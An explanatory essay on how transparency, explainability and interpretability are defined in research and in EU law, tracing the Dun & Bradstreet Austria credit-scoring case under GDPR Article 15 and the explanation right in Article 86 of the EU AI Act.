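# Explaining AI decisions: transparency, explainability and interpretability in law and in research

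## What transparency, explainability and interpretability each ask for

Banks, employers and public agencies use software that learns patterns from past records to help decide who gets credit, a job or a benefit, and the people it scores often cannot find out the reasons for their scores. Legislators have responded with laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to information about automated decisions. Other laws require companies to publish facts about their systems. Researchers in a field called explainable AI develop methods for working out why a model produced a given output. Lawyers and researchers both use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability, but they often mean different things by them.

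A bank might turn down a woman's loan application because a model's score for it falls below the bank's cut-off. She wants grounds she can contest, such as a late payment she never made, so that she can have the record corrected. A regulator inspecting the bank wants records of what data went into the model, who tested it and for which groups of applicants it errs most. The engineer who maintains the model wants to know which inputs mattered, because a score that depends heavily on an odd input may point to a fault. A researcher who studies such models wants to know the internal steps that turned the entries on the form into a score. The bank could satisfy any one of these people and leave the other three with nothing they can use. A complete test file, for example, would not tell the applicant whether the bank had counted a late payment against her.

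### Three words, several meanings

Transparency is openness about a system's existence, its purpose, the data it learned from, and how its developers designed and tested it. A bank can be open about all of this and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular loan. A system is explainable if someone can account for its particular outputs in terms a given audience understands. In research, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. In the loan case, the regulator wants transparency, the applicant and the engineer want different kinds of explanation, and the researcher wants interpretability.

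Those senses are common, but statutes, standards and papers depart from them and sometimes swap them. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, instead uses interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. If a bank promises an "interpretable" credit model, a reader who follows NIST would therefore expect an explanation in terms of lending, while a reader who follows the white paper would expect an account of the model's internal workings.

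Definitions of transparency also vary. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) defined it as a model's output being sufficient for someone to evaluate compliance. Its later framework defines it as the extent to which information about a system reaches the people who deal with it. NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as separate concepts, whereas *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU AI Act, treats the latter two as dimensions of transparency. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that the law start drawing explicit boundaries between the terms. Its own definition of transparency requires that people without a technical background can understand a system's internal mechanisms, so a developer could publish everything about a large model and still not meet it.

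Some of the confusion comes from the dictionary senses of "transparent", which can describe an object one can see through or a process that is open to inspection and free from secrets. *Transparency and Explainability*, a training resource from the Alan Turing Institute, adopts both senses, but computer scientists lean towards the first and lawyers towards the second. In *Get Your Act Together*, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) found that explainable-AI research treats transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a quality of the dealings between a system, its developers, its users and society. The law values it mainly because it lets people assign responsibility when something goes wrong. They think some of this misunderstanding is unavoidable because a legal demand for transparency is not an engineering specification,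 and they criticise computer scientists who read it as one and then call it infeasible. That is a fair reply to some of the complaints about explanation laws, but it doesn't settle what a bank should disclose.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) made the early and still standard case that "interpretability" has no single meaning. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, noticed that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature pointed to the second. He sorted the uses into two families. The first concerns how the model works, and he called it transparency, which adds to the confusion over terms. The second consists of post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact and may be useful without revealing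 how the model works.

Lipton also argued that people want interpretability when the quantity a model optimises, usually accuracy on past cases, differs from what they care about. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and lawful, but only productivity is easy to express as a number to maximise. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should choose a specific definition and show that the model meets it.

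Researchers have mostly not taken the advice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. The figures are rough, since the researchers made only 25 spot checks and the model matched their own reading in 88% of them, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error. In October 2026, Zhong, in *GFGE*, still described the terminology as inconsistent, with some researchers separating explainability from interpretability and others using them interchangeably.

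Usage is converging to some extent. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any work that explains or analyses a model. Much of the work it discusses is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal features and computations that cause a neural network's behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify that research as post-hoc explainability and reserve "interpretable" for models that people can read by design. In September 2025, the international standards body ISO published a technical specification with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title. It describes ways to meet the explainability objectives of stakeholders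 including academics, companies and policy makers, so what counts as explained still depends on who the explanation is for.

### What a person can read

How much anyone can explain depends heavily on the kind of model. The simplest kind, a scorecard, is a table of points. Suppose every applicant starts at 500, loses 35 for each recent late payment and 50 if her debts are high, and gets the loan if she scores at least 440. An applicant with two recent late payments and high debts scores 380. She can see that without the late payments she would have scored 450 and got the loan, and that paying down her debts alone would have raised her score only to 430.

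Many lenders derive such tables from logistic regression. The model multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the products to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models this way and, as Lipton notes, gave interpretability as a reason.

A tree ensemble is harder to follow. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, there are up to 32,000 end points, and one applicant's score is the sum of 500 numbers reached through 3,000 questions. Although anyone can read a single tree, nobody can hold the whole sum in mind, and the effect of the applicant's debts on her score depends on all her other answers.

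Lipton proposed a strict test for this, which is whether a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The small scorecard passes. But he denied that any family of models passes automatically, because a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even short models can mislead, since the weight on one input may change sign depending on which other inputs are included. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes inputs for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

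A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, cannot pass the test. It converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic with its parameters (also called weights), and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the values of the parameters, and there are billions of them. Reading all the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 220 years, and many models are far larger.

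She would also understand no more at the end, which matters more than the length. Each row of a scorecard has a meaning because a person chose the input and labelled it, whereas no weight in a language model stands for late payments or debt. Each weight has its effect only in combination with huge numbers of others, and the combinations that matter change with the input text. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that older expert systems, which programmers built from explicit logical rules, left a chain of reasoning that a person could follow. A trained network contains no such chain.

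A network can be fully disclosed without being understood. Some developers publish all of a model's weights, which is about as complete a disclosure of the model itself as a law could require. But Moshkovitz and colleagues write that the field lacks "a fundamental understanding" of why AI models produce their outputs, and they make no exception for models with public weights.

Disclosure is still useful. Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods require a model's weights and the numbers it computes internally as it runs, so outsiders cannot apply them to the many frontier models (the most capable of their time) whose developers keep these private. Someone with access can also test a model without understanding how it works, for instance by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the results.

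A system can also be interpretable without being transparent. A bank's staff may understand a ten-row scorecard but keep it as a trade secret, so a refused applicant learns no more about the decision than if a neural network had made it. A law requiring publication would solve this problem for the scorecard but not for the network, because nobody has an explanation of how the network reached its decision.

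### One refusal or the whole model

An engineer can explain a single output or the system's general behaviour; specialists call these local and global explanations. An accurate local explanation can miss a serious problem in the system's general behaviour. Lipton retells the case of a model, built from patient records, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. They did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A local explanation of one patient's low score would have been accurate and would have looked harmless. The general rule was dangerous because, if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it.

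Knowing how a model treats applicants in general is not enough to explain a single decision. Debts may weigh heavily across all applicants without being the reason this applicant was rejected. Feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, can show whether they were the reason in her case, but the result may not hold for a neighbour whose form differs slightly. Lipton warned that, with image classifiers, changing a single pixel can produce a very different map of which parts of the image mattered.

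### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, reproduces an example that shows the difference. A classifier labelled a photograph of a husky as a wolf, and an explanation method traced the mistake to the snow in the background. That explanation sounds absurd, but it is useful because it exposes the fault. A caption about pointed ears and grey fur would have satisfied more people but hidden the fault.

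Lipton worried that developers would, deliberately or not, optimise explanations to please people. He pointed out that people already give such explanations, as when a university attributes an admission decision to "leadership" when it was really based on race or gender. Expertise may not protect readers from being misled. According to research that Ramachandram and colleagues cite, specialists trust an explanation because it agrees with what they already know, while laypeople rely more on its faithfulness.

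Researchers have devised several tests for faithfulness, but they measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another, as Moshkovitz and colleagues describe. A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless. An applicant who is told that the model would have approved her if she were ten years older has an accurate explanation but nothing she can act on.

### For the applicant or for the expert

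Broniatowski's main example is similar to the loan. An algorithm recommends rejecting someone who wants to rent a flat. It is useful for the applicant to know that she has no rental history, because she can start building one. An analyst would want the regression coefficients and the applicant's values, so that he could calculate the result and see that it falls below the threshold. Both accounts of the refusal are true. Broniatowski calls the applicant's version an interpretation and the analyst's an explanation, and NIST follows this usage. He compares them to what people need to know when a car's warning light comes on. The mechanic needs to know that the fuel flow is irregular, while the driver needs to know to visit a mechanic.

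He concludes that a designer must always ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" At present the answer is seldom the person whom a law protects. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, more than half gave debugging models as a goal, while three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. About 44% said they had trouble explaining the results to end users. The sample is small and probably tilted towards enthusiasts, whom one would expect to have solved that problem before others did.

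Any demand for an explanation, whether from a statute, a court or a laboratory, therefore raises the same four questions: who may ask, what they may ask for, who can supply it and who can check it. In the loan case, the last is the hardest to answer. The bank may have bought its model from another company and have little more than the score. If it tells the applicant that late payments were the reason, she can check whether she paid late, but she would need access to the model to check whether that affected her score. Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". If nobody outside the bank can check the explanation, the bank may send a letter that meets the wording of its duty to explain but leaves her unable to understand, check or contest the refusal.

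## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the GDPR right to an explanation

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had found her creditworthiness too low. She asked how the company had reached that rating. The dispute lasted for years and resulted in the leading European judgment on explanations of automated decisions, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

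The Austrian data protection authority first ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade-secret protection meant it did not have to tell her more. It had told her only her score and that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. It held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic, or at least to say properly why it could not, and its judgment became final.

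The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although CK had received nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information the company had given her implied very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The judges saw clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue. In February 2022 they asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, what the company had to tell her and whether she had a right to be able to check it.

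### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

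Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell a person if it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Article 15 uses the same wording and lets her ask for this information.

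Recital 71 is the only one of these provisions that mentions an explanation. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers, and lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have.

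### The argument over a right to explanation

Scholars began arguing about this before the GDPR applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. They saw this as a challenge for machine-learning researchers to take up.

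Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one particular decision, and argued that the GDPR requires only the first. Legislators had considered putting an explanation of the decision into the binding text but left it in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give information around the time they obtain the data, usually before they have decided anything, so it can hardly include the reasons for a decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave it the same meaning. They concluded that the GDPR provides a limited "right to be informed", which trade secrets could narrow further.

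The argument from drafting history was serious, but the argument from timing was weaker because a person can make an Article 15 request at any time, including after a refusal, when there is a decision to explain.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and enable her to use her other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system in general could be separated from explaining a particular decision, since anyone who knows how the system works and what its inputs were can work out why it gave a certain result. That is true of a short scorecard but much less so of a large neural network.

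Advocate General Richard de la Tour, an independent adviser to the Court, cited all three papers in his opinion on CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024). He adopted Selbst and Powles's functional reading, under which how much a company must tell someone depends on what she needs to understand the result and contest it.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK had a right to an explanation under Article 15 only if someone had made an automated decision about her, and a credit agency can argue that it only supplies a score and leaves the decision to its client. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, showed how this left people stuck between the bank and the agency. The bank refused a loan because of the score but gave no information about it, while the agency sent only general information, arguing that it had not made the decision.

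The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency. As Richard de la Tour summarises the judgment, an agency that automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet her payment commitments is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with her. The agency therefore has to explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds companies whether or not anyone invokes it.

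The Court had put CK's case on hold until it decided SCHUFA, and then asked the Vienna judges whether they still needed an answer. They did, because SCHUFA had settled who must explain, but not how detailed the explanation must be or what should happen when an agency claims a trade secret.

Article 22 covers only decisions made without real human involvement, a limit that Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not share. Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the decision at the end of the process. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023, brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud, and it maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic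 and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. It also ordered Ola to explain, among other things, the score it used to estimate how likely a driver was to commit fraud, and it did not accept that trade secrets justified the companies' refusal to provide explanations.

### What the Court required

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had treated these as separate kinds of explanation. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, since a person must understand the reasons for a decision to make effective use of her Article 22 rights to express her point of view and contest it. Legislators had left the explanation out of the articles, but the judges did not treat this as decisive and cited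 recital 71 in support.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The Court based this wording partly on a comparison of translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, while the English and German words suggest information that is both understandable and valuable, and the judges decided that all these senses apply together. The English text has "logic", while the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish has one for principles.

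Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges were objecting to complexity, so a ten-row points table with a few sentences of guidance might well be enough. They also held that a company still has to give an explanation when its calculations are complicated. A lender is therefore in breach if nobody there can explain its model, and it must find a way to explain the model or use another one.

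The Court went on to describe a modest explanation that might satisfy this demand, which sounds like the kind that critics of explanation laws call impossible. For profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might have told her, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. A company can produce such a statement for any model, however opaque, by changing an entry and running the model again, and some methods search for the most useful change. Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed such explanations, in a paper with Chris Russell, because they don't require looking inside the model.

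This is a low minimum, though. If CK's age and address had both lowered her score, the company could have mentioned only the address, and she would not have known that her age counted against her. Richard de la Tour had argued that the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and the weight of each criterion, in line with guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The Court cited the same guidelines but did not mention weights in its answer. It is also not entirely clear whether she must learn how the company used her data. The English text of the judgment requires that she can understand which of her data the company used, while the Court's press release, Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how". The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, since listing a procedure's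 inputs does not explain it.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the start, and national law largely supported this position. Austria's data protection statute generally excluded access that would reveal a business secret. Blasek recounts that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under pre-GDPR law, that SCHUFA's formula, the weights of its elements and its comparison groups were protected, and that this protection took precedence over the public interest in transparency.

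The Court of Justice rejected any such general rule. It accepted that trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but a company may not decide where the limit lies. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much to pass on. Under recital 63, secrecy can never justify withholding everything. Nor can a member state fix the outcome in advance by statute, as Austria had done.

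The Vienna judges had foreseen that if only the authority sees the formula, CK must rely on the authority's reading of it and cannot use the details to build her own case. Richard de la Tour expected the conflict to be rare, because the explanation he had in mind would not include the algorithm. His point holds if the explanation is only meant to help CK understand the decision, but the Vienna judges also wanted her to be able to check the explanation.

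### Telling a true explanation from a false one

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to say what CK would need. The expert listed:

- the personal data from which the company had formed each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different people receive the same value

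She could have used these to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had obtained with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour's fuller account, the list was to include at least 25 comparable cases and identify the people in them.

An invented agency can show why other people's scores matter. It gives everyone a value between 0 and 100 for age, for district and for time at the current address, and averages the three. A woman of 31 gets 40 for her age band, 20 for her district and 60 for her time at the address, so her score is (40 + 20 + 60)/3 = 40. The phone company requires 50. The agency does not want to admit that it marks people down for where they live, so it tells her that the score depends on age alone. When she checks, her value for age and her score are both 40, so the explanation fits.

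A second applicant's score shows that the rule is false. He is 28, in the same age band, and also gets 40 for age, but he gets 80 for his district and 60 for his time at the address. His real score is 60, while the false rule predicts 40. Many formulas can give the right answer for a single case, but a false formula that has to reproduce 25 other scores will fail unless it is very close to the true one.

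But such a list would show CK the private finances of 25 strangers. Richard de la Tour suggested that the company could give her anonymised examples, which would help her understand her own score. These examples would do less to protect her against a dishonest company, since she could not tell whether the people in them existed.

The Advocate General did insist that, in principle, the information must let CK verify that there was "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court followed him on most points but left this requirement out of its answer. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets CK check whether her personal data are correct, and it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the result it had reported to her. The explanation has to describe what the company "actually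 applied", so a false one is unlawful, but CK would still have to find out that it was false.

She discovered this, or at least suspected it, by luck, because the information she received was favourable and the refusal contradicted it. If the company had sent her a low score and a plausible reason, nothing would have looked wrong to her, to the City of Vienna or perhaps to the court.

Under the judgment, the data protection authority is best placed to check an explanation, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company. It could rerun the formula on CK's data and compare the outcome with the score the phone operator received. But it will do so only if a case reaches it, through either a complaint or a company's own claim that its explanation contains a secret. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised its clients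 to have a simple explanation ready, so that they could avoid having to disclose technical information such as algorithms. This is sound advice, and a company that follows it in good faith is doing what the Court asked, but a company acting in bad faith could also follow it and send its customers much the same letter.

### Courts and authorities since 2025

The judgment sent CK's case back to the Vienna Administrative Court, which has to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her. It is unclear whether she has received her explanation. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour became enforceable. Austria's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, had also suspended another complaint until the ruling.

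In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body of the country's financial service providers about requests for explanations of credit scores. It said that a general description would probably not be enough and that the answer had to address the individual case. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports another case, in which a credit agency had denied making any automated decisions. The court applied the SCHUFA test and found that the agency had broken Article 15.

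Proving that a client drew strongly on a score has been harder. In Germany, Bayreuth's regional court made this easy for claimants. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), it presumed that if a business pays for an agency's scores, its decision depended on them, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has been stricter. In June 2026 it decided the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation. The lower court had found that a mail-order company looked up his score in April 2019, and that such companies may automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments if a customer's score is too low. It had not established whether the company refused him anything. The judges set the lower court's ruling aside because Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of a score only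 if the score lies behind a concrete decision, not merely a possible one.

That reading is defensible, because Article 15 refers to Article 22, which is about decisions. But online shops seldom give their reasons. A customer may see only that the option to pay by invoice is missing, and he then has to prove that a score removed it before he can ask how the agency calculated the score. CK did not have to prove this because her operator had told her that creditworthiness was the reason.

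Even a clear order does not guarantee an explanation. The Uber drivers won a judgment in Amsterdam that set a penalty for each day of delay. Uber still gave two of them too little information, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in accumulated penalties. CK also had a final judgment, but it carried no daily penalty, and the authority that should have enforced it accepted the word of the company in that case.

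*Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request for the Court of Justice to rule on automated credit scoring under Article 22.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 itself may also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. It has been going through the legislative process since then, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Article 22 currently forbids solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead state the conditions under which they are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

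The second change matters more in practice. Today a phone operator that relies on the contract exception faces the objection that an employee could have looked at the application. Under the proposal, that objection would fail. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition, while industry groups welcomed the clarification. Someone in CK's position would keep her rights to contest the decision and ask about its logic, but she would find it harder to argue that a machine should not have decided alone.

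The member states seem to have been less keen than the Commission to change Article 22. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, discussed a first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft no longer appeared to include the change to the article's structure. The Council agreed its formal position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes that position in some detail and mentions no change to automated decisions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the governments did not change the article.

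The Council's text does affect the right of access on which CK relied. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it can show that the requester had an abusive intention, for instance because they sent many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single question after a refused contract would be very unlikely to qualify, but the change would give companies another argument for not answering.

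Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has agreed its own position. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) predicted in its December newsletter that the negotiations would take at least two to three years, which would put any change at the end of 2027 or later. Until then, the current Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 apply.

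## Article 86 of the EU AI Act and the duty to make output interpretable

CK could rely on the GDPR because a credit score had in effect decided her application. Many organisations give software a smaller part in their decisions. Suppose a logistics company buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the applications with the scores beside them. He rejects a woman who scored 41, partly because of the score and partly because her CV shows two years without work. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover her case, since a person made the decision and had other reasons too. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is meant to give her a right to an explanation anyway.

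In the Act's terms, the company that developed the program is its provider, and the logistics company, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. *Article 86*, as given on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the part the system played in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The Commission left such a right out of its original proposal because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions. The European Parliament insisted on adding it.

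### Who may ask, and about which decisions

Any affected person may ask for an explanation, whether or not they are a customer of the company or an EU citizen. Lawyers disagree about whether companies may ask too. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, would let a small firm ask why an AI credit score led to its being refused a loan, while other commentators limit the right to natural persons (human beings). The dispute matters less for loans, since the Act's entry on credit scoring refers only to natural persons.

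The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes uses such as recruitment, staff management, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, public benefits, policing and migration. Uses outside the list are not covered, so a person rejected by a private landlord's screening program would have to show that the program amounted to credit scoring.

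A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment. In AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a legal scholar warned that these exceptions might be "devils in disguise", since companies could use them to avoid the rules. The danger is smaller for systems that score people because, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note, the exception never applies to systems that profile people, such as programs that rate job applicants. It is less clear whether the exception covers a tool that only sorts CVs into folders, and the provider makes the first judgement. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system.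 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the register entry, but national authorities, unlike rejected applicants, can still ask for the full assessment.

Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. This wording does not require the decision to be fully automated, and Hospes and colleagues conclude that even a fully human decision counts if the output was relevant to it and more than marginal. Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so some commentators would exclude decisions that a system only partly prepared.

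Hospes and colleagues answer that an article outranks a recital. Their reading is also preferable in practice, because Article 86 would add little if "mainly" were the test. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the GDPR has covered a score if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. That already includes most decisions that rest mainly on a score, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the explanation. Under the "mainly" test, the woman who scored 41 would lose her right to an explanation if the recruiter gave the score and the two years without work equal weight.

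The decision must also have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase "they consider" makes her own view relevant, although a company could still dispute that the effect was significant. Whether purely financial losses qualify is contested. Hospes and colleagues think that some do, depending on their type and size.

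It is usually easy to tell who owes the explanation, because the employer or insurer that makes the decision also runs the system. In CK's case, the credit agency ran the system and the phone operator made the decision. Hospes and colleagues think someone in CK's position could probably claim against the agency, and could use Article 15 of the GDPR to identify it.

### What the deployer must explain

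The system's role is the easier part to explain. For Hospes and colleagues, it includes the stage at which the deployer used the system, how much of the outcome the system determined, how much room a person had to depart from it, and whether that person did so in this case. The logistics company would have to tell the applicant that a program had scored her and that the recruiter saw the score. A candid answer could also reveal that he never shortlists anyone who scores under 50. In that case the score decided the outcome, and she may have the GDPR's stronger rights after all.

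The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. Parliament's more specific version would have entitled people to "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data", but negotiators took out the input data. Hospes and colleagues still think the deployer must identify the data it used, because nobody can contest a decision without knowing what went into it. They also think it must explain how much each factor counted. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom they cite, does not think the article generally requires a deployer to say which input features mattered most, unless those features are themselves main elements of the decision.

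The drafting history counts against Hospes and colleagues' reading, because the legislators removed the words "input data" from the text. But in CK's case, the Court of Justice considered a similar argument about the GDPR and gave more weight to what a person needs to contest a decision. Recital 171 supports the same reasoning for Article 86, because it requires the explanation to give people a basis for exercising their rights.

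The difference in wording between the two laws may cause more trouble. CK was entitled to learn the procedure and principles behind her score, while Article 86 refers to the elements of the decision, which the employer makes. The company could truthfully write that the main elements were a suitability score of 41 and two years without work. The applicant would not know why she scored 41, so she could not tell whether the program had misread her CV or marked her down for her age. A court that takes recital 171 seriously should reject this explanation, but the text of the article does not clearly rule it out.

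BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, warns that without official guidelines the right to explanation could become a "purely formal obligation". Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks that explanations cover the system's purpose, the specific data the deployer used and how those data led to the outcome. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse. It says the explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or missing human oversight.

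The last demand is too much to expect of a letter about one decision. A single case seldom reveals bias, and the applicant would need other people's results or the provider's test records to find it. The letter can give her grounds for suspicion, which an inspector can then investigate. BEUC's own enforcement proposal suits these limits better, since people would first ask for an explanation and then complain to the authorities if the answer suggests a breach.

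Even a complete list of factors can leave someone puzzled. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) mentions research that found dog owners to be less creditworthy on average. If a lender named an applicant's dog as a main element of its decision, the explanation would be true and plainly worded, but the applicant would not know whether the dog was a sensible ground or an accident of the data.

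Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the answer. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which a company normally has one month and must reply in plain language and free of charge.

### What the provider has to supply

The logistics company can explain the 41 only if the provider makes that possible. Article 13, in Chapter III of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine too much.

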